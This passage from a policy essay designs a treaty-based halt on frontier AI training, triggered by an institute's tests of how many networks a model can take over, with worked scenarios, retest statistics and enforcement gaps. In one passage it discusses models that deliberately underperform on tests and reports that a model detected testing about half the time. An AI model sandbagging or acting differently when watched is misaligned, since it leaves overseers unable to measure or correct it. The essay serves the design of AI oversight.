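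Anthropic has proposed something similar for evaluators, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Evaluators would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would keep companies from picking the most lenient one.

The halt starts as soon as it is announced because a developer could use any delay to finish a training run, much as oil companies could have hoarded oil after a finding.

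The 180-day limit makes the treaty easier to sign. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals plan for restrictions to end, because broad restrictions also give up the benefits of AI. OpenAI's proposal for common limits is incomplete in this respect because it makes further progress depend on a safety milestone without specifying the milestone or who would verify it, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out.

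#### A clear breach

Testing starts on 1 March, and a new model takes over 24 of the 50 networks. The institute publishes the result by 22 March, and all developers stop that day. Lifting the halt takes twelve votes, and only ten governments vote to lift it, so it stands. Any four governments can uphold a finding by doing nothing. The director doesn't need courage to start the process, because a halt would also have followed if the institute had published nothing.

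The weak point is enforcement, because no police force could compel the government where the developer works to order the halt if it refused. The monitored data centres described in *The Closing Window* would help, since other governments could see that training was continuing and cut off the supply of new chips. Without that monitoring, the halt would depend on goodwill, as oil sharing did.

#### A disputed measurement

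This time the model takes over 11 of 50 networks, or 22 percent. In the developer's own test, it took over 8 of 50, or 16 percent. With so few networks, chance alone typically moves the result by about 6 percentage points, so both results are compatible with a true rate of 20 percent, which is the trigger threshold.

In 1979 officials could treat uncertainty as a reason to wait. Here the halt begins on the institute's figure, but the developer may demand one retest on 100 more networks within 14 days. Suppose the model takes over 17 of them. The total across both tests is then 28 of 150, or 18.7 percent, so training resumes and only the isolation and restricted access remain. The typical error is still about 3 points, and the true rate could be above 20 percent. But the institute was choosing between neighbouring steps, so a mistake does less harm than it would if the choice were between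 a full halt and no measures.

The design has no good way to handle a model that deliberately does badly on tests. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that they were testing it. Evaluators may also lack the access they need to detect deliberate underperformance. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) says that AI companies have let outside evaluators in but have not given them the full, employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

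The restart test has the same problem. If the attempts are independent, 300 failures in a row make a success rate above 1 percent unlikely, because at a 1 percent rate all 300 would fail only about 5 percent of the time. But the result covers only the kinds of attack the team thought of. Westover expects disputed evidence and commercial pressure to turn such safety reviews into a stamp of approval for companies that continue dangerously. Having a second team run the retest reduces the commercial pressure but doesn't remove it.

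#### Serious harm below the threshold

Now the model takes over only 3 of the 50 networks, so no measure applies and the developer releases it. A criminal group then uses many copies to attack 1,000 hospitals and companies. At the same 6 percent success rate, the copies take over about 60. The test measured how often one attempt succeeds, but the damage also depends on the number of attempts. The oil trigger similarly did not account for high prices.

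Lowering the threshold to 3 networks would catch this case, but it would also restrict many models that never do any harm, and governments would soon look for exceptions. A separate rule for incidents seems better. If an attack with a model seriously harms more than 20 organisations, the institute can restrict access to the model for 30 days, and 8 governments can vote for a longer or stronger restriction. This is close to the procedure the IEA adopted in 1984. The rule can deal with harms nobody foresaw, but if governments can't agree, the restriction ends after 30 days.

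#### Who would sign it

The IEA's members weakened their trigger by telling officials how to apply it, without amending the treaty. Under this design, loosening the thresholds or instructing the institute to wait would take the same 12 votes as stopping a halt. But the institute would need to be free to replace the test networks, because developers would learn what was in the old ones. A director who wanted to avoid a finding could use that freedom to choose harder networks.

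A government whose companies lead in AI would have the most to lose by signing a halt treaty. The United States accepted a comparable position in 1974 in return for protection against an embargo. A halt treaty would benefit the leading government by holding back its rivals too. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could agree on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes without trusting each other, if each is confident enough that the other is also restrained. No government can yet check its rivals' training runs the way oil importers could check each other's storage tanks.
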